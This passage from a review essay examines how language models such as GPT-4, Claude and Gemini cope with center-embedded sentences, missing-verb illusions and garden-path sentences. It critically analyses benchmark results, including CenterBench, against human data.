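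| Examples | Same length, depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Varying length, depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 90.5 | 98.0 | 41.0 | 99.5 | 74.0 | 26.0 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 98.0 | 33.5 | 91.5 | 83.0 | 15.0 |
| 15 | | | | 95.0 | 100 | 63.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 100 | 43.5 | 87.0 | 99.0 | 60.0 |
| 25 | 99.5 | 100 | 84.0 | | | |
| 30 | 99.5 | 100 | 69.0 | | | |

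GPT-4 was probably not counting words. With 15 examples, it answered every depth-3 question correctly even though the noun phrases varied in length, and with 20 examples, it did better at depth 4 when the lengths varied than when they didn't. The other models had much more trouble with the second test. GPT-3.5's best score at depth 2 was 87.0%, and Llama 3 70B never scored above 22.5% at any depth.

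A model could still pass both tests by counting noun phrases instead of words. All the examples had the same depth as the test sentence, and the verb in question was always in the same position within a test. At depth 4, the answer about the second verb always consists of the fourth noun, the verb and the third noun, and a model could learn that pattern from the examples without using grammar. Giving examples at one depth and asking questions at another would help rule this out. Lampinen did this for verb agreement, with examples of depth 1 and test sentences of depth 2, but Hardt did not.

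The scores at depth 4 also vary more than chance would explain. GPT-4's score fell from 84.0% with 25 examples in the prompt to 69.0% with 30, a drop over three times the margin expected from testing 200 sentences. The choice of examples may have mattered as much as the number.

Hardt suggests that GPT-4 comes close to "pure competence", meaning the unlimited grammar that Miller and Chomsky attributed to speakers, with much weaker limits on memory than people have. On this view, the examples only help the model to "interpret and perform the task". But GPT-4 needed no help with the task at depth 1, where it answered every question in the right format. The examples must have helped it with the deeper sentences themselves, either by prompting it to use a rule it already had or by directing it to the relevant part of the sentence. Hardt calls the evidence "far from conclusive", and it conflicts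 with a fourth test, on grammaticality, where GPT-4 did no better than chance with five examples.

In an informal survey by Hardt, nine people answered similar questions and got 88.9% right at depth 1, 61.1% at depth 2 and 52.8% at depth 3. They did better than GPT-4 without examples at depths 2 and 3, but worse than GPT-4 with examples. Practice may help people much less than it helps GPT-4. *The language faculty that wasn't* reviews decades of experiments on sentences of depth 2 and reports that training and clues from meaning each improve performance only a little.

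### CenterBench

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025), presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, introduced CenterBench, a much larger test of clues from meaning. It has 9,720 questions about 360 sentences of depths 1 to 6. Half the sentences describe plausible events, such as "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over". The other half have the same clause pattern but describe odd events, such as "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied".

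GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences. For the implausible ones, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 list typical verbs for each noun. A program then gave each noun a verb typical of the next noun, and gave the last noun a verb typical of the first. The researchers checked all the sentences by hand and corrected those with too few verbs or an impossible order of events, such as a dog that chases a cat after a boy has caught the dog.

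Each noun in a sentence gets six questions, two at each of three levels of difficulty. The table shows them for "The dog that the mailman startled barked", where X stands for the noun being asked about.

| Type | Difficulty | Question | Answer for the dog | Answer for the mailman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action performed | Easy | What did X do? | bark | startle the dog |
| Agent identification | Easy | Who startled X? | the mailman | the dog (see below) |
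| Entity count | Medium | How many distinct entities are in the sentence? | 2 | 2 |
| Nested dependency | Medium | What did the entity that was startled do? | barked | barked (see below) |
| Causal sequence | Hard | What series of events led to X's action? | the mailman startling the dog | no prior events |
| Chain consequence | Hard | What is the consequence of X's involvement? | none | the dog barked |

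Nobody in the sentence startles the mailman, so two of the questions about him are worded differently: "What was affected by the mailman?" and "What did the entity acted upon by the mailman do?"

The team tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each with and without reasoning (for DeepSeek, the reasoning version was a separate model, DeepSeek-R1). They told the models that the sentences were center-embedded and asked them for a short answer with no explanation. Without reasoning, average accuracy fell from about 80% at depth 1 to between 24% and 52% at depth 6, depending on the model and the set of sentences.

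Those averages combine very different questions. The easy questions come closest to asking who did what. This table gives the percentages for them, first for the plausible set and then for the implausible set.

| Model | Depth 1 | Depth 3 | Depth 6 | Depth 6 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.2 / 95.4 | 84.1 / 66.9 | 80.9 / 43.0 | 94.6 / 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.2 / 98.3 | 81.7 / 54.2 | 54.6 / 32.7 | 79.1 / 69.0 |
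| DeepSeek-V3 (R1 with reasoning) | 99.6 / 95.3 | 68.4 / 48.9 | 45.6 / 20.1 | 89.5 / 68.8 |

All three models parsed nearly every depth-1 sentence correctly. The average at that depth is only 80% mainly because of the hard questions, on which Claude scored 44.5% for plausible sentences and 51.2% for implausible ones. Nesting can't explain those low scores, because Claude almost always correctly identified who startled whom.

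The hard questions are about causal links that the grammar doesn't state. "The dog that the mailman startled barked" describes two events, and the clause about the mailman identifies the dog. The startling may well have caused the barking, but the sentence doesn't say so. In another of the plausible sentences, a mouse evades a cat and the cat pounces, and the expected answer would be that the evading led to the pouncing. The instructions were to write "no prior events" or "none" if no causal link existed, so a model that read the sentence strictly would lose points.

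#### Gaps between the two sets

Plausibility affected some types of question far more than others. These are averages over all depths for the three models without reasoning.

| Type | Plausible | Implausible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action performed | 78.8 | 51.2 | 27.6 |
| Agent identification | 74.6 | 59.5 | 15.1 |
| Entity count | | | 5.0 |
| Nested dependency | | | 1.8 |
| Chain consequence | 14.8 | 20.4 | −5.6 |

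Madhusudan and colleagues conclude that the models track structure in shallow sentences and increasingly "abandon" it for meaning in deeper ones. The small gap on nested dependency questions doesn't fit this very well, since those questions also require linking verbs to nouns. But a model could answer them without considering the nouns or what they usually do, because the verbs come in reverse order and the answer is always the verb right after the one in the question. In the bicycle sentence, for example, the thing that was "hit" is the car, and what the car did was "bumped", the next verb.

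The results on the chain consequence questions also have a simple explanation. The expected answer for the outermost noun is always "none", and a program that always wrote "none" would get 22% of these questions right, more than the models did on either the plausible or the implausible sentences. The models may have answered "none" more often when a causal link was hard to imagine, as with an elephant that neighs at a horse, and so scored a few points higher on the implausible sentences. The team argues instead that familiar associations led the models away from the true chain of events in the plausible sentences.

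The paper's abstract reports a median gap of up to 26.8 points, while the main text reports an average gap of "over 9" points at depth 6. The larger number is for Claude alone and covers all depths. The team describes it as the median of 36 gaps, one for each combination of depth and question type. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's scores, which differ by less than 10 points on average between the two sets. The number is more likely the difference between the two sets' medians.

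The difference between two medians can be much larger than the typical gap between paired scores. Suppose a model scores 10, 20, 70, 90 and 95 on five kinds of plausible question and 10, 15, 40, 85 and 95 on the implausible versions. The medians, 70 and 40, are 30 points apart, but the average gap is 8 points and the median gap is 5.

The gap widens up to depth 4 and then levels off. Averaged across the three models' published scores, it is about 1 point at depth 1, then 7, 10, 12, 12 and 11 points at depths 2 to 6. On the easy questions alone, it rises from 2 points at depth 1 to about 31 at depth 4 and ends at 28. Falling scores may have left less room for a difference at the deepest levels.

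### What the plausibility gap measures

The obvious explanation for the large gap on easy questions is reliance on meaning. In "The fly that the spider that the bird …", anyone can guess that the spider caught the fly. However, the two sets of sentences differ in wording as well as plausibility.

GPT-4 filled the plausible sentences with common verbs such as "saw" and "chased", while the implausible ones contain rare or clumsy phrases such as "echolocated" and "took food orders from". When several of these appear in a row, it can be hard to see where one verb ends and the next begins, as in "lane-split past orbited cycled around blared the siren at". An answer to "What did X do?" has to reproduce such a phrase, and this type of question has the largest gap.

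Differences in scoring may have widened that gap slightly. The team checked the automatic scores for the whole plausible set by hand and corrected the 1.05% that were wrong, mostly for answers to "What did X do?" that were right but incomplete. For the implausible set, they report checking only Claude's answers to hard questions. If all the errors were in answers to "What did X do?", correcting them could have raised the plausible score for that question type by about 6 points. That leaves most of the 27.6-point gap unexplained, unless the longer verbs in the implausible set caused many more scoring errors.

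Madhusudan and colleagues anticipate the objection about wording. They argue that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible, and that it would be very hard to find enough odd but grammatical verbs for the original nouns in chains of up to seven. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the gap measures how much familiar wording helps and does not show that a model has stopped using structure. Claude still got 43.0% of the easy questions right on implausible sentences of depth 6, where guessing by meaning would usually lead to a wrong answer.

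#### A slip that looks like a shortcut

How the program swapped the verbs creates another problem. One implausible depth-4 sentence begins "The waiter that the mailman that the teacher" and then adds a police officer and a photographer. The table lists its nouns from outermost to innermost.

| Noun | What the noun did, by the grammar | Who usually does this |
|---|---|---|
| waiter | delivered mail | mailman |
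| mailman | lectured to the waiter | teacher |
| teacher | read rights to the mailman | police officer |
| police officer | photographed the teacher | photographer |
| photographer | seated the police officer | waiter |

For every verb except the innermost, the usual agent is the noun one clause deeper than the verb's actual subject. A model that is off by one clause can therefore seem to be choosing an agent because it is plausible.

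Gemini's written reasoning about this sentence shows how the two can look alike. The question was "Who read rights to the mailman?", and the correct answer is the teacher. Gemini interpreted the sentence to mean that the police officer read rights to the teacher and the teacher lectured the mailman. Under that interpretation, nobody read rights to the mailman, and the instructions allowed only the name of an agent, so Gemini gave no answer. The team treats this as a refusal to report something implausible.

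A parsing error explains it at least as well. Gemini took "the photographer seated" to mean that the photographer was sitting down, reading "seated" as a reduced relative clause like the one in "the chef hired last month". That left "photographed" as the photographer's main verb and shifted the later verbs too. Gemini also kept the waiter as the one who delivered the mail, which the grammar requires even though a waiter is unlikely to deliver mail.

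In another example, of depth 6, Gemini answered that the bicycle "cycled around" when the correct answer was that it orbited the ambulance. Gemini may have chosen "cycled around" because bicycles cycle, or because it is the verb immediately after "orbited". One could test these explanations by counting how often wrong answers in each set use a neighboring verb, and whether that verb comes before or after the correct one. If the errors are slips of one position, they should be as common in plausible sentences, where the meaning makes the wrong verb unlikely.

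#### Using the same words in both versions

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by rearranging the same words. The SyntaxGym sentences about the flower and the girl do this, but only at depth 1. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, used sentences without nesting, such as "The bartender blended the cocktail" and "The cocktail blended the bartender", each followed by two unrelated clauses. To make the task harder, they put sums between the words. The models could ignore the sums in one condition but had to solve them in another before answering a yes-or-no question.

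GPT-4o relied more on plausibility when it had to do the arithmetic. Its accuracy on implausible sentences dropped in four of the six sentence types the researchers analyzed. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency, but their accuracy stayed close to 100%. For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, the presence of the sums usually lowered accuracy on implausible sentences, and solving them generally made no further difference.

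This supports part of the CenterBench argument, because the plausibility gap grew with difficulty even though both versions used the same words. Other kinds of difficulty may not have this effect. Emura and Sugawara cite a 2024 study by Asami and Sugawara in which longer sentences lowered accuracy on both plausible and implausible sentences. Nobody has yet tested deep nesting with the same words in both versions, so we don't know how much of the CenterBench gap is due to plausibility.

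#### Plausibility and people

Madhusudan and colleagues also contrast the models with people, whose scores showed no consistent effect of plausibility. The human scores come from a pilot with 24 volunteers and eight sentences, one from each set at each depth from 1 to 4. Three people read each sentence and answered six questions about one of its nouns, for a total of 18 answers per sentence. On the plausible sentences, people got 83% right at depth 1, 67% at depth 2, 39% at depth 3 and 72% at depth 4.

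Nesting surely doesn't get easier between depth 3 and depth 4. Each condition had only one sentence, so a confusing sentence or an easy noun could cause the apparent improvement. The hard questions are also as debatable for people as for models. The pilot can't show whether plausibility helps people more at some depths than at others.

Older research suggests that meaning helps people understand nested sentences, although researchers disagree about how much. *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* notes that early studies found these sentences easier when the nouns and verbs matched in meaning. The paper suggests that someone reading about a report that a doctor made may misremember the opening as "the report by the doctor". If the next verb is "annoyed", the mistake can go unnoticed, because reports annoy people. "Cured" makes the mistake less likely,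 because doctors cure people and reports don't, so the model predicts less effort at the sentence's last verb. Meaning here helps the reader keep the correct structure, which is a milder effect than abandoning structure.

### Reasoning mode

Reasoning mode narrowed the gap on easy questions. At depth 6, Claude's fell from 37.9 points to 2.7, Gemini's from 21.9 to 10.1 and DeepSeek's from 25.5 to 20.7. All three models gained more on the implausible sentences than on the plausible ones. (Over all question types combined, Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible set.)

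Claude could therefore usually work out who did what in a sentence with seven nouns, even when the events made no sense. It scored 43.0% when it had to answer at once, without reasoning. A model that can write out its reasoning can solve these sentences by listing the nouns, listing the verbs and matching them in reverse order. The instructions mentioned center embedding, so a model could have recalled this procedure from a linguistics textbook. High scores with reasoning show that Claude could solve the sentences as puzzles, and people with pencil and paper might well do the same.

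Claude's accuracy on the hard questions rose from 18.0% to 58.8% on the plausible set at depth 6 and from 15.6% to 60.8% on the implausible set, so it still missed about 40% of them. These errors probably have more to do with judging what counts as a cause or a consequence than with the "fundamental structural processing limitations" that Madhusudan and colleagues propose, since Claude answered over 90% of the easy questions about the same sentences correctly.

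#### Lower scores with reasoning

Reasoning lowered some scores, mostly in shallow sentences. On easy questions at depth 1, Gemini fell from 97.2% to 80.0% for plausible sentences and from 98.3% to 88.3% for implausible ones. On medium questions about implausible sentences at depth 1, Gemini fell from 100% to 80.0% and Claude from 95.0% to 82.5%. The models answered each question ten times without reasoning but only once with it, so the reasoning scores are somewhat less stable.

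Part of the loss on medium questions may come from the answer key. One question asked for the number of entities in "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his case". The key gives 3, for the three people. Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all answered 4, because they also counted the case. DeepSeek used 2,658 tokens (words or pieces of words), switching between counting the case and leaving it out, and at one point produced a guess that the expected answer was 3.

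The team presents this as overthinking. In the discussion, they even describe 4 as the correct answer that Claude and DeepSeek found before doubting it, which contradicts the answer key. A case is arguably an entity, and the same question arises throughout the implausible set with phrases like "delivered mail" and "blared the siren". A model that answers quickly may count only the people or vehicles, while one that reasons can also consider whether the mail counts. CenterBench also repeats the counting question for every noun in a sentence, so a single disagreement about what counts as an entity can lose a model up to seven points.

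The reasoning texts differed greatly in length and quality. On the question about the mailman's rights, Claude listed the clauses, found a mistake, started again from the innermost clause and reached the right answer in 601 tokens. DeepSeek needed 3,498 tokens to reach the same answer, partly by guessing what the question's author must have intended. These are a few selected examples, and the team doesn't report how often each kind of error occurred.

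#### Smaller and newer models

Amouyal and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning in a wider range of models, using sentences of depth 2. Reasoning helped most of the small models. Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 gained 33 points, and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model went from 25% to 86%. But the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, lost 27 points. o4-mini improved from 69% to 82% when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

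The effort setting made no difference for o3 and GPT-5, which both already scored 98% at low effort, compared with 32.3% for people. GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model in any of these comprehension tests, and the newest models in the CenterBench results are from earlier that year. The prompts contained no depth-2 examples, so GPT-5 didn't need the kind of help that GPT-4 had needed in Hardt's test. But all the questions were about the innermost verb, and searching to its left would have been enough to answer them.

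## Judging whether a nested sentence is grammatical

The comprehension tests used only complete sentences. Researchers can also remove one of the verbs and see whether a reader or a model still accepts the sentence as grammatical. People often accept these incomplete sentences at depth 2.

"The patient who the nurse who the clinic had hired met Jack" has three subjects but only two verbs. The complete version has "admitted" before "met". Without it, "met" could be the nurse's verb, since a nurse can meet a patient. But then "Jack" has no place in the sentence, and "the patient" has no verb. The error appears only at the end, and readers who take "met" as the patient's verb miss it.

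### The missing-verb illusion in people

Edward Gibson and James Thomas published the first experiment on this illusion in 1999. Participants rated the incomplete sentences no worse than the complete ones on a questionnaire, even though they had discussed seven practice examples and could reread each sentence. Christiansen and MacDonald later showed people the words one at a time and made the two versions the same length. Their readers rated the incomplete sentences higher.

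Gibson and Thomas think that readers forget the middle verb is still to come. By the word "clinic", a reader expects several things, and each takes up one unit of memory for every noun since the expectation arose. The clause about the nurse needs a verb and a slot for its object, the patient. These take up 2 units each, because two nouns, "nurse" and "clinic", have appeared since. The clause about the clinic also needs a verb and an object slot, which take up 1 unit each. Gibson and Thomas assume that the main verb takes up no memory, so the total is 6 units. If that is too much, the reader drops the expectation that uses the most memory, which is the nurse's verb and its object slot, at 4 units together.

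Vasishth, Suckow and colleagues (2010), in *Short-term forgetting in sentence comprehension*, looked for the illusion in reading times. They used sentences such as "The carpenter who the craftsman that the peasant carried hurt supervised the apprentice", with and without "hurt". In a self-paced study, 49 English speakers read the word after the last verb faster when "hurt" was missing. An eye-tracking study and another study with more words between the verbs gave similar results.

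German readers did the opposite. In both a self-paced and an eye-tracking study, they slowed down at the last verb when the middle one was missing, as if they were still waiting for it. German puts the verb at the end of every subordinate clause, so its readers get a lot of practice in waiting for verbs. German also requires commas around relative clauses, but adding commas to the English sentences did not help English readers. (For the second of the two comma experiments, the text reports the usual English pattern but the published coefficients have the opposite sign, so one of them is probably wrong.)

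Vasishth and colleagues concluded that a language's grammar affects what readers forget by shaping their reading experience. They point to a 2009 study in which a simple recurrent network reproduced both the English and the German pattern. If they are right, whether a language model shows the illusion may depend on the language of its training text.

The German evidence is mixed, however. Häussler and Bader (2015), in *An interference account of the missing-VP effect*, found the illusion in German in two experiments, one of which measured reading times instead of asking for judgments. They attribute the illusion to interference from similar candidates when a reader reaches a verb and has to find its subject in memory. They consider this a better explanation than limited memory or lack of practice.

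### Asking models directly

*Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (Dentella, Günther and Leivada, 2023) used 80 sentences, five grammatical and five ungrammatical for each of eight constructions. The study asked two versions of GPT-3 (text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003) and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" It repeated the question ten times for each sentence.

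The models were right 57.2% of the time, and 74.7% of their answers were "yes". The newer GPT-3 version output "yes" 89.1% of the time, so it accepted nearly every grammatical sentence and most of the ungrammatical ones. Eighty people, ten for each construction, judged the same sentences. Overall, they did about as well as the models on the grammatical sentences and far better on the ungrammatical ones.

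The center-embedded sentences were the kind that produces the missing-verb illusion. One incomplete sentence begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman" and ends "was stolen later", leaving out "won", the verb that goes with "the athlete". The models accepted only about half of the complete sentences, even though they tended to answer "yes". Dentella and colleagues took this as a sign that the models don't grasp structural relations between words and do well only where word order or nearby words indicate the answer.

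The same results also resemble the human illusion. For every construction, the models were less accurate on the ungrammatical sentences than on the grammatical ones. So if they accepted about half of the complete center-embedded sentences, they must have accepted sentences with a missing verb about as often or more often, much as people did in the earlier experiments.

The wording of the sentences may have contributed. Dentella and colleagues note that one contains "the child who the lawnmower had startled", where a strict reader would want "whom". Anyone who rejects sentences for that reason will reject both the complete and the incomplete ones and score 50%, even if they notice every missing verb.

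### Comparing probabilities

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, retested the two GPT-3 versions on the same material without asking them any questions. For each sentence, they wrote a second one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and they counted a model as right if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The models scored at or near 100% on every construction except center embedding.

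Hu and colleagues also found that the people in the 2023 study judged center-embedded sentences correctly 47.1% of the time. This figure is based on ten people judging ten sentences, so it is best treated as chance. Even so, it weakens the case that these sentences show models lack an ability people have.

A pair with a missing verb is also an awkward test of probability, because the complete sentence is longer and every added word lowers a sentence's probability. If "admitted" has a surprisal of 9 bits in the sentence about the patient, the complete sentence can be more probable only if the words after "admitted", together with the full stop, have at least 9 bits less surprisal than they do in the incomplete one. Swapping two adjectives, as in another of the eight constructions, avoids this problem because the length stays the same. Christiansen and MacDonald controlled for length in people,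 and a fair test of models would have to do so too.

#### Why the two methods disagree

On most of the other constructions, the GPT-3 models failed when asked whether a sentence was grammatical but succeeded when researchers compared probabilities. Answering the question also requires interpreting "grammatically correct" and turning knowledge of grammar into a "yes" or "no". *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* tested 16 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and found that they often favor one answer to yes-no questions regardless of the facts. The wording of the instructions also affects the answers. People in the 2023 study had pressed C for correct or N for not correct, while the models had answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the C and N instruction, the newer GPT-3 version lost its bias toward "yes", though both versions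 still scored near chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people across the eight constructions combined.

A model can assign a sentence a probability without any instructions, but that probability reflects much besides grammar, such as the topic and the choice of words. *The dog bark* is ungrammatical, yet a model may well give it a higher probability than a long, correct sentence about medieval tax law. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) explains why comparing the probabilities of paired sentences can still test grammar. The two sentences of a good pair convey nearly the same message, so most other influences on their probability cancel out and the remaining difference reflects grammar.

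Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this procedure holds people and models to different standards. People had judged one sentence at a time, while the models only had to rank two. The researchers therefore looked for a single surprisal cutoff that would separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. The best cutoff classified only 60% of sentences correctly for one GPT-3 version and 58% for the other, hardly better than the answers to direct questions. For 13 other models, the best cutoffs classified 55% to 61% of sentences correctly.

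These low figures don't show that the models lack a grammar, because no probability cutoff could separate all grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, even for a perfect speaker of English. Suppose an ungrammatical sentence has a probability of one in a billion. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most a billion sentences can be that probable. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since there is no limit on their length, so all but at most a billion of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical one. The reply is still right that people can usually judge a sentence without seeing a partner for it, and that probability alone doesn't explain how a model could do that.

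The same researchers also questioned GPT-4's good score. The test sentences were online before the second test, so newer models might have been trained on them. Hu's team also left out an answer that contained neither C nor N, and counted an answer as correct when it added a C to an invented sentence. If such answers count as errors, people score higher than both GPT-3 versions, but not higher than the newer models.

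None of this settles much about center embedding. On those sentences, the GPT-3 models did poorly by either method, and people were at chance.

### Later tests

Hardt gave GPT-4 a similar task in late 2024. Half of the 200 sentences at each depth were complete, and the other half lacked a verb, as in "The teacher the student the driver saw is happy". The table shows the percentage of sentences GPT-4 judged correctly. Guessing would score 50%.

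| Solved examples | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5 | 41.0 | 49.5 |
| 5 | 48.5 | 52.5 | 46.0 |
| 10 | 83.5 | 66.5 | 59.0 |

The first two scores are too low to be easily explained by guessing. With equal numbers of complete and incomplete sentences, a score of 40.5% means that GPT-4 accepted the incomplete ones 19 percentage points more often than the complete ones, unless some answers were marked wrong for their format. Christiansen and MacDonald's readers had the same preference.

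Ten examples made a large difference at depth 2 and a small one at depth 4. Hardt considers GPT-4 with ten examples notably better than people, since Gibson and Thomas's participants had seven practice sentences and still fell for the illusion. But those participants gave ratings, which can't be directly converted into a percentage of right answers.

GPT-4 could also have learned from the examples to count verbs instead of applying grammar. At depth 2, a complete sentence in Hardt's template has two verbs in a row before the final "is happy", and an incomplete one has a single verb. Ten solved examples of the same depth are enough to reveal this. At depth 4 the difference is between four verbs and three, which is easier to miss, and the scores fall. They would also fall if GPT-4 were matching subjects with verbs, so we can't tell from the table which it was doing.

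In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) compared native speakers' acceptability judgments with surprisal from GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2. Both models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical center-embedded sentences, but only by degree, while the speakers' judgments were categorical. Wang concludes that models confuse rare constructions with ungrammatical ones. That may be true, but surprisal is a continuous measure, so it cannot produce a categorical judgment without a cutoff, whatever the model knows. Wang's speakers were sensitive to the grammar of these sentences, unlike the ten people who scored 47.1%. The choice of sentences may explain the difference, because a missing verb at depth 2 is unusually hard to spot.

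Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested o3-mini at its high effort setting. Their team includes all three researchers from the 2023 study. They asked the model whether "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John" is acceptable. It said yes, though it didn't recommend the sentence for everyday use. When they asked it to diagram the sentence, it added a second "met".

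The team tested only one sentence, once in a chat and three more times through OpenAI's programming interface, with no human scores for comparison. The sentence is also nearly the one that people accept, and the team asked the model whether it was acceptable. The extra "met" is more informative, because it suggests that the model repaired the sentence without noticing. A model with time to check its answer should have been able to count three subjects and two verbs. o3-mini dates from early 2025 and is the newest model in any of these grammaticality tests.

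### Competence and performance

Following Miller and Chomsky, linguists distinguish competence, which is knowing a language, from performance, which is using it in real time. Researchers disagree about whether models' errors, like people's, can be attributed to limits on performance rather than a lack of competence.

*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (Ziv, Lan and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models can't separate whether a sentence is grammatical from how likely it is. People can recognize that a sentence is correct but unlikely, as with nested clauses, or likely but incorrect, as in "The keys to the cabinet is on the table". The paper takes people's errors on nested sentences as evidence of a memory limit. Unlike "John ate apple the", which is simply wrong, these sentences get harder with each level of nesting, and a pronoun in the innermost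 clause can change how hard they are. A grammar that banned deep nesting would not explain these differences. A language model computes only how likely the next word is, and Ziv and colleagues know of no reason to think that asking it for a judgment reveals a separate sense of correctness.

When Dentella and colleagues asked models about the same sentence again, the models often changed their answers, and repetition made them neither steadier nor more accurate. People improved in both respects. Dentella and colleagues argue that models should be at least as steady as people because they don't get tired or distracted. The difference is real, but the models ran at default settings, which make them choose words partly at random, and people could remember their earlier answers.

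In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) give the other side's general reply that models have performance limits of their own, which researchers who look only for human limits will mistake for a lack of competence. One example is the bias toward "yes" that disappeared when the instructions changed. Hardt goes further and suggests that a strong model could show grammar more clearly than people do, as a vacuum chamber shows the laws of motion without air resistance.

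The simplest argument on this side is that English speakers also accept sentences with a missing verb, so accepting one doesn't prove that a model has no grammar. Giving GPT-4 examples also removed many of its errors, as it had with Chinchilla's errors in verb agreement. But Hardt's examples contained the pattern being tested, so they could have taught GPT-4 the answer, whereas Chinchilla's examples worked even without nested clauses.

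Ziv's team also sees no reason to think that more time or working memory would change how models handle center embedding. The CenterBench results contradict this, at least for comprehension, since Claude correctly answered far more questions about deeply nested sentences when it could write out its reasoning. One could object that Claude was solving a puzzle rather than reading, but in Miller and Chomsky's comparison, someone who needs paper to multiply long numbers still knows how to multiply.

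Hardt tested missing verbs only at depths 2 to 4, where people fail too. Testing depth 1 would be easy and would help explain the errors. Removing a verb there leaves something like "The patient who the nurse admitted", which English speakers would hardly accept as a complete sentence. If a model reliably rejected such fragments but began to fail at depth 2, its errors would look like the effect of overload. If it accepted them, either it hasn't learned that every subject needs a verb or the prompt failed to convey the task.

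## Asking what garden-path sentences mean

Garden-path sentences are grammatical, so researchers usually test what readers think they mean. In 2001, Christianson and colleagues asked students "Did the man hunt the deer?", and researchers now ask language models the same kind of question. *BERT shows garden path effects* (Tovah Irwin, Kyra Wilson and Alec Marantz, 2023) reported that BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words, also misreads such sentences, though its errors follow a different pattern from people's. In 2024, Andrew Li and colleagues found more human-like errors in four other models.

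In *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) put the same questions to more than 4,500 people, 32 models, and partly trained versions of the open model OLMo.

### Why people think the man hunted the deer

The study used subject/object sentences and considered three reasons readers might wrongly answer "yes". They may not fully reanalyze the sentence, they may assume the man hunted the deer because people often hunt deer, or "hunted" may seem incomplete to them without an object. All three reasons can apply at once.

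Each reason suggests a change that should raise accuracy. Reversing the clauses, as in "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", removes the garden path. Replacing "deer" with "child" makes the wrong reading implausible. Another change is to use verbs such as "wash" and "roll", which, like "dress" in the 2001 study, are complete without an object. The team wrote or borrowed 45 sets of sentences with verbs like "hunt" and 24 with verbs like "wash".

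Each person saw one sentence word by word and had five seconds to answer. The models received a few solved examples without garden paths, followed by the whole sentence and the question. A model's "accuracy" appears to be the average probability it gave to the right answer, so a model that gives "yes" and "no" similar probabilities scores about 50%. The table lists the percentage for the garden-path version first, then for the version with the clauses reversed.

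| | Hunt the deer | Hunt the child | Wash the dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.3 / 19.8 | 48.0 / 56.0 | 30.4 / 63.7 |
| GPT-4 | 8.7 / 15.7 | 62.0 / 82.7 | 22.3 / 82.5 |
| GPT-4o | 17.2 / 12.1 | 79.2 / 83.3 | 38.4 / 70.8 |
| o1-preview | 68.0 / 43.6 | 88.9 / 91.6 | 91.7 / 99.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.9 / 22.4 | 36.4 / 55.0 | 20.3 / 46.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction-tuned | 6.0 / 16.7 | 42.1 / 83.1 | 12.3 / 90.1 |

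All three reasons mattered for people. Making the object implausible helped most, raising accuracy on garden-path sentences from 13.3% to 48.0%. Reversing the clauses helped a lot with verbs like "wash" but little with "hunt the deer", where the gain of 6.5 points was not quite significant (p = 0.065). People understood the main clause, answering 95.4% of questions like "Did the deer run into the woods?" correctly, so five seconds was probably enough time.

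Four in five people answered "yes" even when the sentence had no garden path, presumably making the same ordinary inference as the students in 2001. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer is "Not necessarily", but like earlier researchers they counted "yes" as wrong. The 13.3% therefore reflects sensible guesses about hunters as well as any misreading.

With verbs like "wash", "no" is more clearly right, and the drop from 63.7% to 30.4% is good evidence that the garden path misled people. Some of these sentences still leave readers to guess. In one, a river floods while a valley "kept on living quietly", and the river may well have flooded the valley.

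Most models showed the same pattern, often more strongly. With verbs like "wash", reversing the clauses raised GPT-4's accuracy by 60 points and the instruction-tuned Gemma's by 78, compared with 33 for people. A model that just tended to answer "yes" would have scored equally badly on both versions, so these models must have been sensitive to the garden path.

The best model was o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, with an average of 78%. It did well with "wash", but on "hunt the deer" it scored 68.0% with the garden path and only 43.6% without. Misreading can't explain the lower score on the easier sentence. Perhaps the model answered the garden-path version strictly because it resembled a grammar puzzle, but made an ordinary inference from the other version. Prompting models to reason step by step made no significant difference in this study.

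The team also compared which sentences were hard for models and for people. Across all 228 sentences, larger models matched people more closely in every model family. Models of all sizes matched people well when the researchers ranked only the six conditions in the table, but six conditions are much easier to put in order. Surprisal at the disambiguating word, measured in Gemma 2 9B, did not predict which sentences people got wrong (a correlation of 0.01).

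### Paraphrases and pictures

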